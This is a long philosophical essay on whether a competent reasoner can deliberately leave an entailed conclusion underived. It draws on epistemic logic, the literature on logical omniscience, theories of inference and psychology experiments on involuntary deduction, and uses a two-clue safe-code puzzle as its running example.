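# Whether a capable reasoner can avoid deriving what its knowledge implies

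## What follows from what one knows, and what one actually concludes

Logicians and philosophers distinguish between what follows from a person's knowledge and what the person has actually concluded, which are rarely the same. A chess player who knows the rules and can see the board has all the information needed to find a forced checkmate, but may still miss it. Most such gaps are unintentional and come from a lack of time or skill. A reasoner might also try to leave one on purpose, by not working out a particular consequence of its knowledge while reasoning competently about everything related to it. Whether it could succeed may depend on how capable it is. A reasoner that has to work for every conclusion can avoid one by not doing the work, but one that sees most consequences at a glance might have to do more than that.

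Suppose a safe has a two-digit code whose digits sum to nine, and the first digit is twice the second. If the digits are a and b, then a + b = 9 and a = 2b. Substitution gives 3b = 9, so b = 3, a = 6, and the code is 63. The two clues entail this conclusion, meaning that if they are true, it must be true too, whether or not anyone notices. The substitution is a derivation, a piece of reasoning that someone does at a particular time, in their head or on paper. A person can remember both clues for years without working out the code.

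Harman (1984) argued in *Logic and Reasoning* that the term "rules of inference" in logic books is misleading, because it makes it easy to confuse what follows from one's beliefs with what one concludes. Modus ponens, the rule that q follows from p together with "if p then q", describes a pattern of implication and does not specify what to believe. Reasoning, for Harman, is a procedure for changing one's view, which involves removing beliefs as well as adding them. Harman admitted not knowing what special role, if any, logic plays in that procedure.

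Suppose someone who knows both clues agrees not to work out the code. "The code is 63" is then a forbidden conclusion, and neighboring questions are the permitted questions that share its premises or methods. One neighboring question is whether the code is divisible by three. The first clue is enough to answer this, because any number whose digits sum to nine is divisible by three. A more awkward one is whether the code is above fifty. Answering it requires both clues, but not the code itself. The second clue implies that the first digit is larger, and two digits that sum to nine with the larger one first make at least 54. An honest "yes" narrows the candidates from the ten allowed by the first clue to five.

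### Knowledge as ruling out possibilities

The standard formal model of knowledge cannot represent a person who holds both clues but lacks the code. The model goes back to the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). Its central idea is that knowing something means having information that excludes every possibility in which it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) illustrates this with Zoe, who can hear her yard but not see it. The yard may contain a hen, a dog, both or neither, which makes four "possible worlds". The hen always clucks and the dog never barks. Zoe hears clucking, which rules out the two worlds without a hen. She knows there is a hen because both remaining worlds contain one, but she does not know whether there is a dog because only one of them contains a dog. In general, a person knows that p exactly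 when p is true in every world compatible with her information.

The safe example has a hundred possible worlds, one for each code from 00 to 99. The first clue leaves ten of them (09, 18, 27 and so on up to 90). The second clue alone leaves 00, 21, 42, 63 and 84. Only 63 is on both lists, so anyone who has both clues has one world left, in which the code is 63. By the definition, that person knows the code whether or not she has done the algebra.

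In general, suppose a person knows p, and p entails q. On the possible-worlds account, p is true in every world compatible with her information. Entailment means that q is true in every world where p is true, so q is also true in every world compatible with her information, and she knows q. She also knows every truth of logic, whatever her information, because those truths hold in all worlds. This is called logical omniscience, and Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, describe it as a well-known defect of the account.

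Omniscience does not depend on assuming that people know what they know, or that they know what they do not know. Many versions of the model include one of these principles, and a logician can drop either, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia entry explains, every model of this family still validates the principle that whoever knows p, and knows that p implies q, also knows q. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) still presents omniscience as a problem that S5, the usual strong logic of knowledge, does not solve and that calls for further logics.

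The model also cannot distinguish between two statements that are true in the same worlds. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (Kubyshkina and Petrolo, 2026) adapts the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's example of William III of England. William knew that England could avoid war with France. That statement is logically equivalent to a longer one that adds "and England either can or cannot avoid nuclear war with France". William had no concept of nuclear war, so it would be odd to say he knew the longer statement. His problem differs from the puzzle-solver's because he could not have acquired the concept by reasoning more carefully from what he already knew.

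Hintikka saw at once that a man who knows p "may fail to see that p entails q". His first reply was that the logic describes what a person can defend. Someone who says "I know both clues but I don't know the code" may be sincere, but a bystander could argue him out of it using only premises he accepts, and he would then be irrational to persist. *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* (Jago, 2006) argues that this reply fails as an account of knowledge. Some entailments depend on sentences too long for anyone to parse, so no argument that a real person would accept establishes them. If the reply requires only a proof, rather than an argument the person would accept, it amounts to the claim that q is provable from p whenever p entails q, which gives no reason to call the result knowledge. The objection seems right, but Hintikka's bystander still matters for anyone who means to leave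 a conclusion underived, because anybody could show a person who abstains from working out the code the three lines of algebra that yield it.

### Implicit knowledge, explicit knowledge and credence

A common response keeps the model but takes it to describe implicit knowledge, which is whatever follows from a reasoner's information. Explicit knowledge is what the reasoner has concluded and can use. The person with two clues knows implicitly that the code is 63, but knows only the clues explicitly. Awareness logic includes this distinction by requiring that a reasoner be aware of a statement to know it explicitly. In *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025), the two kinds of knowledge coincide for an agent aware of everything. Harman uses "implicit" more narrowly, for things that one's explicit beliefs obviously imply, such as that 10,001 + 1 = 10,002.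 The wider sense also includes theorems that are far from obvious.

Implicit knowledge is deductively closed, meaning that it contains everything it entails, but explicit knowledge is not. Epistemologists also argue about a different principle called closure, and the shared name causes confusion. In *Epistemic Closure*, Alspector-Kelly states this principle as the claim that if you know P, and believe Q because P implies it, then you know Q. The principle applies only to people who have already drawn the conclusion, so someone who knows P but has never inferred Q is not a counterexample, and the principle gives her no reason to infer it.

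Belief also comes in degrees, and a credence is a degree of belief written as a number from 0 to 1. If all hundred codes seem equally likely, the credence in 63 is 0.01. The first clue raises it to 0.1, and the two clues together ought to raise it to 1. Standard Bayesianism, the usual theory of how credences should behave, assigns credence 1 to every necessary truth, so it too assumes logical omniscience. But a person who has heard both clues and not combined them might still bet as if 63 had a one in ten chance.

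It is open to dispute what such a bet reveals. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, points out that we can observe people's remarks, miscounted change and bad chess moves, but not their credences. Some apparent lapses turn out to be about words. A man in a T-shirt who says he doesn't know whether it is above 50 degrees Fahrenheit may be unsure only about the Fahrenheit scale, not about the weather. Other lapses can't be explained this way. When Schwarz explained to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by three exactly when its digits sum to a multiple of three, there was no step at which she could have said she hadn't known that. She had the information but had not put it together. Schwarz considers this a failure to access information, so a theory of it has to describe how a mind stores and retrieves what it knows, which most formal treatments leave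 out.

### Limits and choices

People leave most of what they could derive underived because deriving it takes limited resources, such as memory and computation. Harman argues that a finite mind that tried to store as many consequences of its beliefs as it could would have no room in memory for anything else. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that how efficiently one can compute an answer bears on philosophical problems, including logical omniscience. The possible-worlds model does not distinguish between two people who have the same information about a large number, even if one could find its factors in an afternoon and the other could not do so in a lifetime.

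A near-omniscient reasoner is one that rarely fails to derive something for lack of time, memory or skill. It is still not logically omniscient, because even one belief has infinitely many consequences, and at any moment the reasoner has left nearly all of them underived. But when it has no answer to a particular question whose answer follows from what it knows, the reason will seldom be that the derivation was too hard.

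A person may also choose not to draw a conclusion. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the legal scholar Christoph Engel define deliberate ignorance as a conscious choice not to seek or use information. In *Reflections on Deliberate Ignorance*, Kornhauser gives the standard case of Liza, a woman who has a relative with Huntington's disease and decides not to find out whether she carries the gene. Liza would need a laboratory test to learn the answer, whereas the holder of the two clues could reach hers by reasoning alone. The definition covers the second case only because it includes choosing not to use information.

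It is not entirely clear how deliberate the choice has to be. If Liza relies on a map application and her sense of direction decays, she chose the application, but Kornhauser leaves open whether she chose the decay. Kornhauser also responds to the suspicion that deliberate ignorance is paradoxical because a person would have to know what she was avoiding. Columbus had no idea that Hispaniola existed, but he could still have stayed ignorant of what lay in the western ocean by refusing to sail there, so a person can decline to pursue a question without knowing its answer. This resolves the paradox when the question is known in advance, as it is with the safe, but it helps less when the unwanted conclusion would come up unexpectedly during other work.

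### Five things "not deriving" can mean

Someone who "has not derived" the code may be in any of at least five conditions, which differ in where the process stops between having the clues and dialing the code on the safe. The epistemologist Rik Peels, cited by Kubyshkina and Petrolo, instead classifies ignorance by a person's attitude to a truth. His six kinds include believing the opposite, suspending judgment and never having considered the matter. For the present question, how the person came to have that attitude matters more.

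She may lack the premises. If she heard only that the digits sum to nine, ten codes remain and she cannot derive the right one. Experimenters create this condition on purpose in double-blind trials, where neither doctors nor patients learn who received the drug. Kornhauser suggests seeing this procedure as a substitute for telling people to ignore what they know, which evidence suggests they cannot fully do. Lacking a concept, as William III did, has much the same effect.

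A reasoner may know both premises without ever having thought of them together, perhaps because she learned one at work and the other from a cousin. Similarly, Schwarz's chess player has every fact about the coming checkmate but fails to put them together. Such failures come in degrees, since a player who can combine two or three facts may fail with seven or eight.

A reasoner may know premises that imply a conclusion and still not draw it. In a story by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts two premises and accepts that they imply a conclusion, but declines to draw it. Each time Achilles appeals to a further principle of logic, the tortoise accepts it as one more premise and still doesn't draw the conclusion. Harman takes from the story that reaching a conclusion requires a readiness to draw it, as well as premises. People usually have better reasons than the tortoise for not drawing a conclusion.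 Often it is trivial, and there is no point in adding it to their beliefs.

Suppose someone uses algebra to work out a safe's combination from a set of clues and gets 63, but doesn't believe it, perhaps because she tried 63 yesterday and the safe stayed shut. The sensible response is to doubt one of the clues. As Harman remarks, reasoning subtracts beliefs as well as adding them, so when beliefs lead to something unacceptable, one can give up a belief. Sometimes it isn't obvious which belief to give up. Harman thinks most people faced with a paradox do best to put up with the contradiction for the time being and keep it fairly isolated.

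Finally, she may believe that the code is 63 but neither say so nor act on it. Jurors are meant to do the same with inadmissible testimony they have heard when the judge tells them to disregard it. Kornhauser distinguishes weak disregard, in which a person merely sets a piece of knowledge aside, from strong disregard, in which she proceeds as though it were false. A physicist who leaves friction out of a model of a rolling ball is doing the latter.

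These cases need separate answers because reasoning ability affects them differently. No reasoner, however strong, can derive the code 63 from the sum of its digits alone. Someone who holds both clues apart, or holds them together without taking the step, needs only three lines of algebra to find the code, and greater ability makes it easier to do that algebra by accident. Someone who disbelieves the answer or keeps quiet about it has already derived it. She can still keep a promise not to reveal the code by saying nothing, but she has already broken any promise not to work it out.

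## Why small obvious steps lead to every consequence

One simple objection to the idea that a competent person could accept both clues to the safe without reaching the code is that each line of the algebra is obvious. Anyone competent who accepts both clues also accepts that 3b = 9, and then that b = 3, and one more step of the same kind gives 63. If she accepts every obvious consequence of what she accepts, she can't stop before the end, even in a proof of ten thousand such lines. If she doesn't accept an obvious step, it is hard to see why anyone should call her competent.

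Philosophers developed this argument while thinking about people who fail to notice consequences of what they know, but it is a bigger problem for someone who means to avoid deriving one. Lack of time or skill can explain why a person overlooks a consequence, but someone who deliberately avoids it has to explain how she can be good at reasoning and still not derive it.

### Credences along a chain

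*Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo 2021) begins with Dr Watson, who has seconds to solve a hard logic problem before Professor Moriarty's bomb goes off. The answer is on a note within easy reach. Watson may reasonably look at it, but standard Bayesian decision theory can't explain why. The theory gives him credence 1 in every logical truth, including the answer, so looking would gain him nothing. A theory that fits Watson has to let him be unsure of some logical truths. It must still constrain his credences, since it would be irrational for him to be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny.

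A natural compromise is to require Watson to respect the obvious entailments and leave him free about the rest. Write q(A) for his credence in a sentence A. He respects the entailment from A to B when q(A) ≤ q(B), which means that he is at least as confident of B as of A. Now take a chain of sentences, each of which obviously entails the next. If he respects every link, then

q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ),

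and therefore q(A₁) ≤ q(Aₙ). He respects the entailment from the first sentence to the last, even if nobody could see it at a glance. Elga and Rayo conclude that no rule can require a single set of credences to respect all the obvious entailments without also requiring it to respect some that are not obvious.

For the safe, the chain could run from "a + b = 9 and a = 2b" to "a = 2b and 3b = 9", then to "a = 2b and b = 3", and finally to "the code is 63". Suppose someone is 95% confident of the first sentence and 10% confident of the last. Her confidence has to fall by 85 percentage points over three steps, so it must fall by at least 28 points in one of them, which looks like a plain mistake. Over a thousand steps, it still has to fall by 85 points in total, but each drop could be less than a tenth of a point, and she might never notice the failure.

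Competent people do sometimes miss what their knowledge implies. Gottlob Frege understood the logical system he had invented and could follow any obvious inference in it, but he did not realize that it led to a contradiction until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902. Elga and Rayo account for such cases by dropping the assumption that a person has only one set of credences at a time, and instead dividing a person's credences among fragments.

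### Bjerring's impossibility theorem

Attempts to repair the possible-worlds model have a similar problem. To avoid logical omniscience, Hintikka later proposed adding impossible worlds, such as one in which both clues hold and the code is 36. If a person has not ruled out that world, she doesn't know that the code is 63. But if the model admits every impossible world, it also allows her to know that it is raining and cold without knowing that it is raining.

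Bjerring, in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, looks for a model of reasoners between these extremes. A "moderately ideal" agent never misses a conclusion that is one step of logic away from what she knows, but may miss conclusions that are further off. She can therefore rule out any blatantly impossible world, meaning one whose sentences yield a contradiction in at most one inference. She may fail to rule out a subtly impossible world, where finding the contradiction takes longer. The model she needs would contain subtly impossible worlds and no blatant ones. Bjerring proves that no collection of worlds can meet these three conditions together:

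1. Some of the worlds are impossible.
2. Every world is complete, so that for any sentence it includes either the sentence or its negation.
3. None of the worlds is blatantly impossible.

The proof treats a world as a set of sentences built with "not" and "if … then". Such a set is consistent if it obeys two rules. It must contain A exactly when it lacks not-A, and it must contain "if A then B" exactly when it lacks A or contains B. (If it obeys both, counting its simplest sentences as true makes all its longer ones true.) An impossible world must therefore break one of the rules. A complete world that breaks the first contains both A and not-A, which is already a contradiction. One that breaks the second may contain A, "if A then B" and not-B, in which case one use of modus ponens produces a contradiction. Otherwise, it contains the negation of "if A then B" along with either not-A or B.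 This also gives a contradiction in one step, because a conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second part false. So every complete impossible world is blatantly impossible.

The safe example illustrates the idea informally. A complete world in which both clues hold and the code is 36 must include either "3b = 9" or its negation. The negation immediately contradicts the clues. If the world includes "3b = 9", it must also include either "b = 3" or its negation, and so on through the algebra. The first wrong entry, wherever it occurs, contradicts the entries before it in one step. The theorem covers only propositional logic, but Bjerring expects similar results for stronger logics.

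Banning blatantly impossible worlds therefore rules out all impossible worlds and makes the agent omniscient again. But if the model includes blatantly impossible worlds, there is no guarantee that the agent can make even the simplest inference.

The only way out Bjerring leaves is to give up the second condition. An incomplete world includes neither "3b = 9" nor its negation, which seems a fair picture of someone who has never considered the matter. But incomplete worlds do not help a reasoner who takes every easy step. Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, restate the problem without worlds. They show that an agent who believes some premises, and believes every trivial consequence of what she believes, must also believe any conclusion that trivial steps connect to those premises. She believes the first intermediate result because it follows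 trivially from the premises, the second because it follows trivially from what she now believes, and so on. Rasmussen (2015), in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Logical Omniscience*, finds the same result in awareness logic. If a person is aware of every easy consequence of what she is aware of, she is aware of every consequence.

### Competence as what a reasoner can reach

These results all assume that a competent reasoner already has the obvious consequences of her beliefs. Duc rejects that assumption in *Reasoning about Rational, but not Logically Omniscient Agents*. Someone who knows A, and knows that A implies B, may not know B until she performs the inference, even if the inference is obvious. Duc's logic therefore replaces "she knows B" with "she knows B after some course of thought". She may know no logical truths at a given moment and still be rational, because she can work them out.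 The logic also assumes that she doesn't forget her premises while reasoning.

Bjerring and Skipper specify how far the reasoner can go by giving her a set of inference rules and a number n, the number of steps she can easily perform. She is competent if she can infer anything within n steps of her beliefs, whether or not she has done so. Suppose she believes p₁, "if p₁ then p₂", "if p₂ then p₃" and so on, and can apply modus ponens only once. She does not yet believe p₂, but if someone asks whether it is true, she makes the inference and immediately says yes.

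Mark Jago considers such oversights "bizarre" but unavoidable, and proposes that it is never determinate which ones a person has. Bjerring and Skipper reply that the oversight in this example is determinate. The only trivial consequence of her beliefs is p₂, so p₂ is the one she lacks, and she is no less competent for lacking it because she can supply it on request. Their view seems better because it explains how she answers correctly, which Jago's proposal does not.

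What a reasoner can derive depends on what she has already concluded. Someone who can take two steps at a time can get from the clues to b = 3 but not to the code. Once she has concluded that b = 3, perhaps while answering a related question about whether the second digit is odd, the code is only one step away, and she can reach it using only permitted steps.

Skipper and Bjerring say explicitly in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents* that this account does not refute the collapse argument. They accept that nobody can believe all the obvious consequences of her beliefs without believing all the other consequences too, so they treat competence as the ability to reach the obvious ones. When n is zero, an agent can infer nothing. If her rules are complete, every consequence comes within reach as n grows without limit, but this means only that she can come to believe each one.

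### What remains when limits fall away

We need no special explanation for why people don't believe everything they could in principle infer. Skipper and Bjerring remark that people's logical ignorance is "Not by choice", since most of us would be proud to settle whether P = NP but can't. Ignorance that comes from a limit on ability would end if that limit were removed.

A small gain in reliability can remove such a limit. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that if each step succeeds with probability p, a chain of t steps succeeds with probability pᵗ. The longest chain a reasoner can complete with probability s is then about ln(s)/ln(p) steps.

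| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | about 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | about 6,930 steps |

A reasoner that gets each step right 99% of the time fails on most hundred-step derivations, so it is unsurprising if it hasn't reached a particular conclusion a hundred steps away. At 99.99%, it almost always completes a derivation of that length if it attempts one, so the number of steps no longer explains why it hasn't reached the conclusion.

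The formula assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every step and never corrected. In a 2025 study, Sinha and colleagues found that language models don't fit these assumptions. They gave the models a list of words with numbers attached and had them keep a running total as words came up. In one test, most models were almost perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns even the best of them was getting fewer than half of its totals right. This was partly because models made more mistakes when they could see their own earlier ones. Models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps. Because the models were given the plan, the test measured only how well they carried out known steps. A hard proof also requires finding the steps, so the table overstates how well a reasoner would do at discovering one, though it understates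 how well a reasoner that checks its work would carry out the steps.

Unreliability also gives a person good reason not to believe the conclusion of a long chain of deductions. Schechter, in *Rational Self-Doubt and the Failure of Closure*, imagines someone who correctly performs a very long series of simple deductions. She ought to suspect that she slipped somewhere, so she ought not to be confident of the conclusion. On this view, her rational credence drops very slightly at each step, and the inequalities in the credence argument fail. Lasonen-Aarnio (2008), in *Single Premise Deduction and Risk*, likewise argues that risk can build up in deductions from a single premise. The argument is convincing for ordinary people, but it weakens as a reasoner becomes more reliable. Someone who knows that she is 99.99% reliable at each step should have only about a 1% doubt that she has gone wrong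 somewhere in a hundred steps, and almost no doubt about three lines of algebra.

Two other explanations do not weaken in this way. One is that the reasoner lacks a rule it needs. Rasmussen points out that a chess computer with unlimited power might still fail to work out whether White can force a win if it lacked one of the rules of chess. Similarly, a reasoner whose only rule is modus tollens can get from "if p then q" and "not q" to "not p", but extra steps will never take it any further. Losing a general rule, however, blocks many conclusions besides the one to be avoided. A person who couldn't substitute one equation into another would be unable to derive this code, but also unable to do most other algebra. The gap would have to be much more specific to leave the person able to answer neighboring questions.

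The other explanation is that the reasoner chooses not to derive some consequences. Duc holds that a reasoner can in theory derive everything her knowledge implies, but only if she has the time and memory and wants to do so. A near-omniscient reasoner rarely runs short of time or memory, so when she fails to derive a consequence, it is usually because she doesn't want to.

### The premise to reject

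A defender of deliberate non-inference can agree that the reasoner believes both clues, that each step to 63 is valid and obvious, and that the reasoner is able to take it. But the defender must reject the premise that a competent reasoner believes every obvious consequence of its beliefs. In the credence version, the defender must deny that competence requires a reasoner's credences to respect every obvious entailment at once.

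Independent arguments support rejecting it. Schechter reads the principle behind deduction as permitting a thinker to believe what she has competently deduced from justified beliefs, without obliging her to deduce anything. Skipper and Bjerring also doubt that a theory of rationality should demand particular inferences, because a person who made every inference within reach would fill her mind with trivia. Neither point quite fits the case of the safe, because the code is not trivia and Schechter allows that there may be a duty to take a stand when an inference is simple and the issue is salient or important. Someone who promises not to work out a code makes it salient, so she needs a positive reason to abstain and can't rely only on the general freedom to leave things underived.

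Rejecting the premise also requires her to skip more than one step. She could skip the substitution and still find the code by listing the ten pairs of digits that sum to nine and checking which one fits the second clue. She has to skip at least one step on every route she would otherwise follow, and a more able reasoner has more short routes. She must also keep skipping steps when questioned. If she infers each obvious consequence as soon as someone asks about it, as Bjerring and Skipper's competent agent does, a bystander can lead her from the clues to 63 in three questions. To resist, she has to understand the last question, be able to answer it and still not draw the conclusion, which assumes that a person can choose not to make an obvious inference.

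## Whether drawing a conclusion is under the reasoner's control

Someone who has both clues to the safe can put down her pencil before doing any algebra, but once she has written 3b = 9, it is much less clear that she can stop herself from concluding that b = 3. Philosophers usually approach this through the broader question of whether people can decide what to believe, and most think people can't.

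### Control over beliefs and control over questions

The philosopher William Alston argued against doxastic voluntarism, the view that people have direct control over what they believe. In 1988 he asked readers whether they could start believing, just by deciding to, that the United States was still a British colony. Even an offer of $500 million would not help, because the money would be a reason to want the belief but not evidence that it was true.

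One explanation, which *Deciding to Believe Without Self-Deception* attributes to David Hume, is that people happen to be unable to believe at will, just as they are unable to hiccup at will. Bernard Williams argued in "Deciding to Believe" that believing at will is impossible in principle. To believe something is to believe that it is true. If a person could acquire a belief at will, she could acquire it whether or not it was true, and she would know this. She could then hardly regard it as a belief about how things are. Rik Peels objected that some beliefs make themselves true, so a person could choose to hold one without ignoring the truth. *"Believing at will is possible"−or is it?* argues that this objection fails. Even if it succeeded, it would not apply to the safe, because believing something about the code does not change the code.

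A person who wants to avoid learning the code is trying to go without a belief for which she has conclusive evidence, whereas Alston's readers were trying to believe something without evidence. Alston thought people had no direct control here either, since someone who sees a car coming down the street can't choose not to believe it is there. But he can choose whether to look down the street, and she can similarly choose whether to ask what the clues imply and how long to spend on it. She has this choice even if the arguments against voluntarism are right, but it is enough only if the code won't come to mind unless she pursues the question.

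### Inference as something a person does

The philosopher Paul Boghossian holds that inferring is an action. *What is inference?* (Boghossian, 2012) uses as its main example a man who wakes up and remembers that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so he concludes that they are wet and picks his shoes accordingly. This takes almost no attention, but Boghossian still counts it as voluntary. In his view, a person infers only if she takes her premises to support the conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that. Boghossian calls this the taking condition. It separates inference from mere association, as when a depressive always follows the thought "I am having so much fun" with thoughts of the suffering in the world.

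The argument for control is that we hold people responsible for their reasoning. We criticize people for reasoning badly but not for digesting badly, because they don't control their digestion. Boghossian (2018) concludes in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* that inferring must therefore be something you could have done differently "had you thought it desirable to do so".

Whether someone can deliberately avoid an inference depends on the point at which she has control. Boghossian describes fully explicit reasoning in stages. The thinker considers something she believes and asks what else it gives her reason to believe. It then strikes her that a second proposition follows. She takes it to follow, perhaps checks whether it is plausible, and finally judges it true. Asking the question and making the final judgment are things she does, but being struck by the answer is something that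 happens to her. Suppose she has clues that imply the code to a safe is 63. By the time she can refuse to judge that the code is 63, she has already noticed that the clues imply it, and anyone who trusts the clues could use that to open the safe. To stay ignorant of the code, she has to avoid asking what the clues imply.

Mark Richard denies that people usually perform their inferences. In his example, someone notices that a light won't go on and finds himself thinking that he probably pulled a wire loose when he changed the bulb. He was not aware of any reasoning. Richard holds him responsible for the new belief only because he can now keep it, check it or give up the premise. Boghossian replies that this makes him responsible for keeping the belief but not for the reasoning that produced it. To cover quick inferences, Boghossian says that people can tacitly take premises to support a conclusion.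 Similarly, someone who has learned the steps for unlocking a phone still follows them while thinking about something else, and can recall them if the phone doesn't unlock.

Several philosophers think the taking condition is unnecessary. Wright (2012) recommends dropping it, and Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that it can't plausibly explain all the knowledge people get by inference. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, hold that inference is at its core a transition between thoughts that follows rules built into the mind's architecture.

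This dispute has limited bearing on the case of the safe. Boghossian aims to describe the reasoning for which we hold people responsible, and he excludes automatic processes such as those that produce a three-dimensional visual image. If an uncontrolled process put "63" into someone's head, Boghossian could say that the person had not inferred it, but the person would still have the code. Finding out whether uncontrolled processes produce such conclusions requires experiments.

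### Inferences nobody asked for

Reverberi, Burigo and Cherubini (2009) reported that people apply modus ponens even when they have not consciously seen one of the premises. *Deduction without awareness* (Reverberi, Pischedda and colleagues, 2012) described a larger set of experiments. Students in Milan read and memorized a sentence such as "if there is a 3 then there is an 8". A digit then appeared for 50 milliseconds between two strings of random characters, which hid it, and nobody in the first experiment reported seeing a digit there. Finally, a visible number appeared, and the students had to say whether it was odd or even, a task that required no deduction.

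When the hidden digit was 3 and the visible number was 8, the 41 students included in the analysis answered about 21 milliseconds faster, out of around 600, than when the hidden digit was irrelevant. The speed-up did not occur when the digits came in reverse order, so a two-way association between 3 and 8 can't explain it. It also did not occur for other valid inferences, including the step from "A or B" and "not A" to B, which most people find easy.

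This may not have been fully unconscious. When another group was told about the hidden digit and asked to name it, they were right 21% of the time, against 10% for guessing. The researchers therefore looked separately at the 18 people, out of 43, who did no better than chance, and found a speed-up of 14 milliseconds. Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, warns against selecting participants in this way. Scores on any awareness test depend partly on luck, so a group chosen for low scores will include people who saw more than their scores suggest. Hernández-Gutiérrez, Sorrel and colleagues (2025), in *The Conscious Side of 'Subliminal' Linguistic Priming*, also warn that a test in a language study may find no awareness only because it has too little statistical power.

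A related result has failed to replicate. In a 2012 study by Ric and Muller, people seemed to follow a one-word instruction to add two digits, even though they could see neither the word nor the digits. Tal and Mudrik (2024), in *No Evidence for Unconscious Initiation and Following of Arithmetic Rules*, repeated this with three times as many trials and better checks on what people saw. They found no effect in either of two experiments, the first with 126 participants after exclusions. This makes the more ambitious claims about unconscious reasoning less believable, but it does not refute the modus ponens result, because following a hidden instruction is more demanding than completing a rule one has just memorized.

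It is also unclear whether the students in Milan deduced anything. Salto (2026) points out in *Logical Deductive Processes as Time Consuming Events* that someone may expect the second half of a conditional, consistent with modus ponens, without deducing it. A student who has just memorized "if there is a 3 then there is an 8" might be more ready for an 8 after seeing a 3 without believing that there is one. Even without a deduction, though, having 63 come to mind might be a problem for a person avoiding the code.

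People also seem to draw conclusions about character without meaning to. In 1984 the psychologists Laraine Winter and James Uleman had people memorize sentences, including one about a secretary who solves a mystery halfway through the book. The word "clever" later helped them recall that sentence, although it did not contain the word and nobody had asked them to judge the secretary. They had probably judged her clever while reading, though they may have made the connection only when they saw the cue.

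### Trying not to infer

In the "reflexive imagery task", psychologists show people a picture or word and tell them not to perform some mental operation on it. *Insuppressible cognitions in the reflexive imagery task* (Yankulova, Zacher and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments that use this task. People told not to think of an object's name or count the letters in that name did both on about 30% of trials. In another study, people who had learned to transform words into Pig Latin tried not to do so and failed about 40% of the time. In *The habituation of higher-order conscious processes* (2023), Elsabbagh, Wright-Wilson and colleagues used the same method to ask people not to add pairs of numbers such as 14 and 2, to see whether the unwanted sums would come less often with repetition.

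The evidence comes from people's reports of their own thoughts, but some of it can be checked. When people tried not to count a small set of dots, the totals they reported were about 90% accurate, which would be hard to explain if they had not counted. The instruction itself may cause some of the failures, because hearing "do not add" may prepare a person to add. Studies of thought suppression suggest that watching for an unwanted thought may also help bring it on.

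People avoided the thought most of the time, failing in 30% of attempts, but someone who wants to remain ignorant has to succeed every time. With an independent 30% chance of failing on each attempt, she would have only about a 3% chance of avoiding the thought ten times in a row. People in these experiments could, however, refrain from saying an object's name aloud, and it is much easier to keep a conclusion to oneself than to avoid drawing it.

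In some experiments, psychologists ask people to judge only whether a conclusion is believable and to ignore whether it follows from the premises, but whether it follows still affects their answers. Ricco, Von Monteza and colleagues (2025), in *Inference complexity and the logic bias effect in conditional reasoning*, varied the form of the inference and the wording of the conclusion, and found that the size of this effect depended on how complex the inference was. Ghasemi, Handley and colleagues, in *Logical intuition is not really about logic*, question whether a sense of logic causes the effect. On either view, people find it hard to ignore some feature of the argument when told to.

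A person who reaches a conclusion by accident can't count on setting it aside afterwards. In 2006 the psychologist Nancy Steblay and colleagues combined 48 studies of inadmissible evidence and found that it still affected mock jurors' verdicts after a judge had told them to disregard it. Jurors seemed to comply better when the judge explained why the evidence was inadmissible.

### When leaving a conclusion undrawn is a fault

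Even if a person can decline to draw a conclusion, doing so might be irrational. Harman's advice not to clutter the mind with trivial consequences excuses most of what people leave underived. But as Dogramaci interprets this advice in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* (2018), a person must still believe a simple or recognized consequence of what she knows if she is interested in the matter or ought to be.

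In an example from the philosopher David Christensen, Kelly is confident that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger and that she is near one, but she does not conclude that she is in danger. Christensen thinks her mistake supports the view that a perfectly rational person would believe every consequence of her beliefs. Dogramaci instead explains the mistake by saying that Kelly ought to care whether she is in danger, while few people have such a reason to care about Fermat's Last Theorem. The same is true of perception. A person need not form a belief about everything in view, but she should notice certain things while walking along a busy sidewalk.

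Under this principle, a competent reasoner need not follow a chain of obvious steps to every conclusion. A person who neither has nor ought to have an interest in the code need not work out b on the way to it. If someone asks whether the second digit is odd, she acquires an interest in b and must accept that it is 3, but she still need not work out the code. On Dogramaci's wording, however, interest alone creates the requirement, so a person who badly wants to know the code and recognizes that it follows from what she knows is irrational if she doesn't believe it, whatever she promised. That seems too strict, since a promise could be a good reason to leave the question alone. But if a child were locked in the safe, she ought to be interested, and the promise would be a poor excuse.

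Jane Friedman's work on the norms of inquiry suggests another reason to leave some conclusions undrawn. In a 2020 paper, she imagines spending an hour counting the windows of the Chrysler Building. She could learn many other things from what she sees and already knows, but doing so would make her lose count. Pursuing one question well therefore requires a person to pass up conclusions that her evidence supports. This is a good defense of someone who ignores the code while answering a different question, but a weaker defense of someone who never returns to it, because the code is no longer a distraction once the other question is settled.

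### Which steps a reasoner can decline

The involuntary inferences in these experiments are short and familiar, and something in front of the person sets them off. None of the experiments shows anyone completing a long derivation against her will. A long derivation requires choosing a method and keeping track of intermediate results, which a person is unlikely to do unless she is pursuing the question. With the safe, she can probably decline to substitute one clue into the other. If she wants to avoid the answer, she should stop before that step, because once she has written 3b = 9, she is in much the same position as someone trying not to add 14 and 2.

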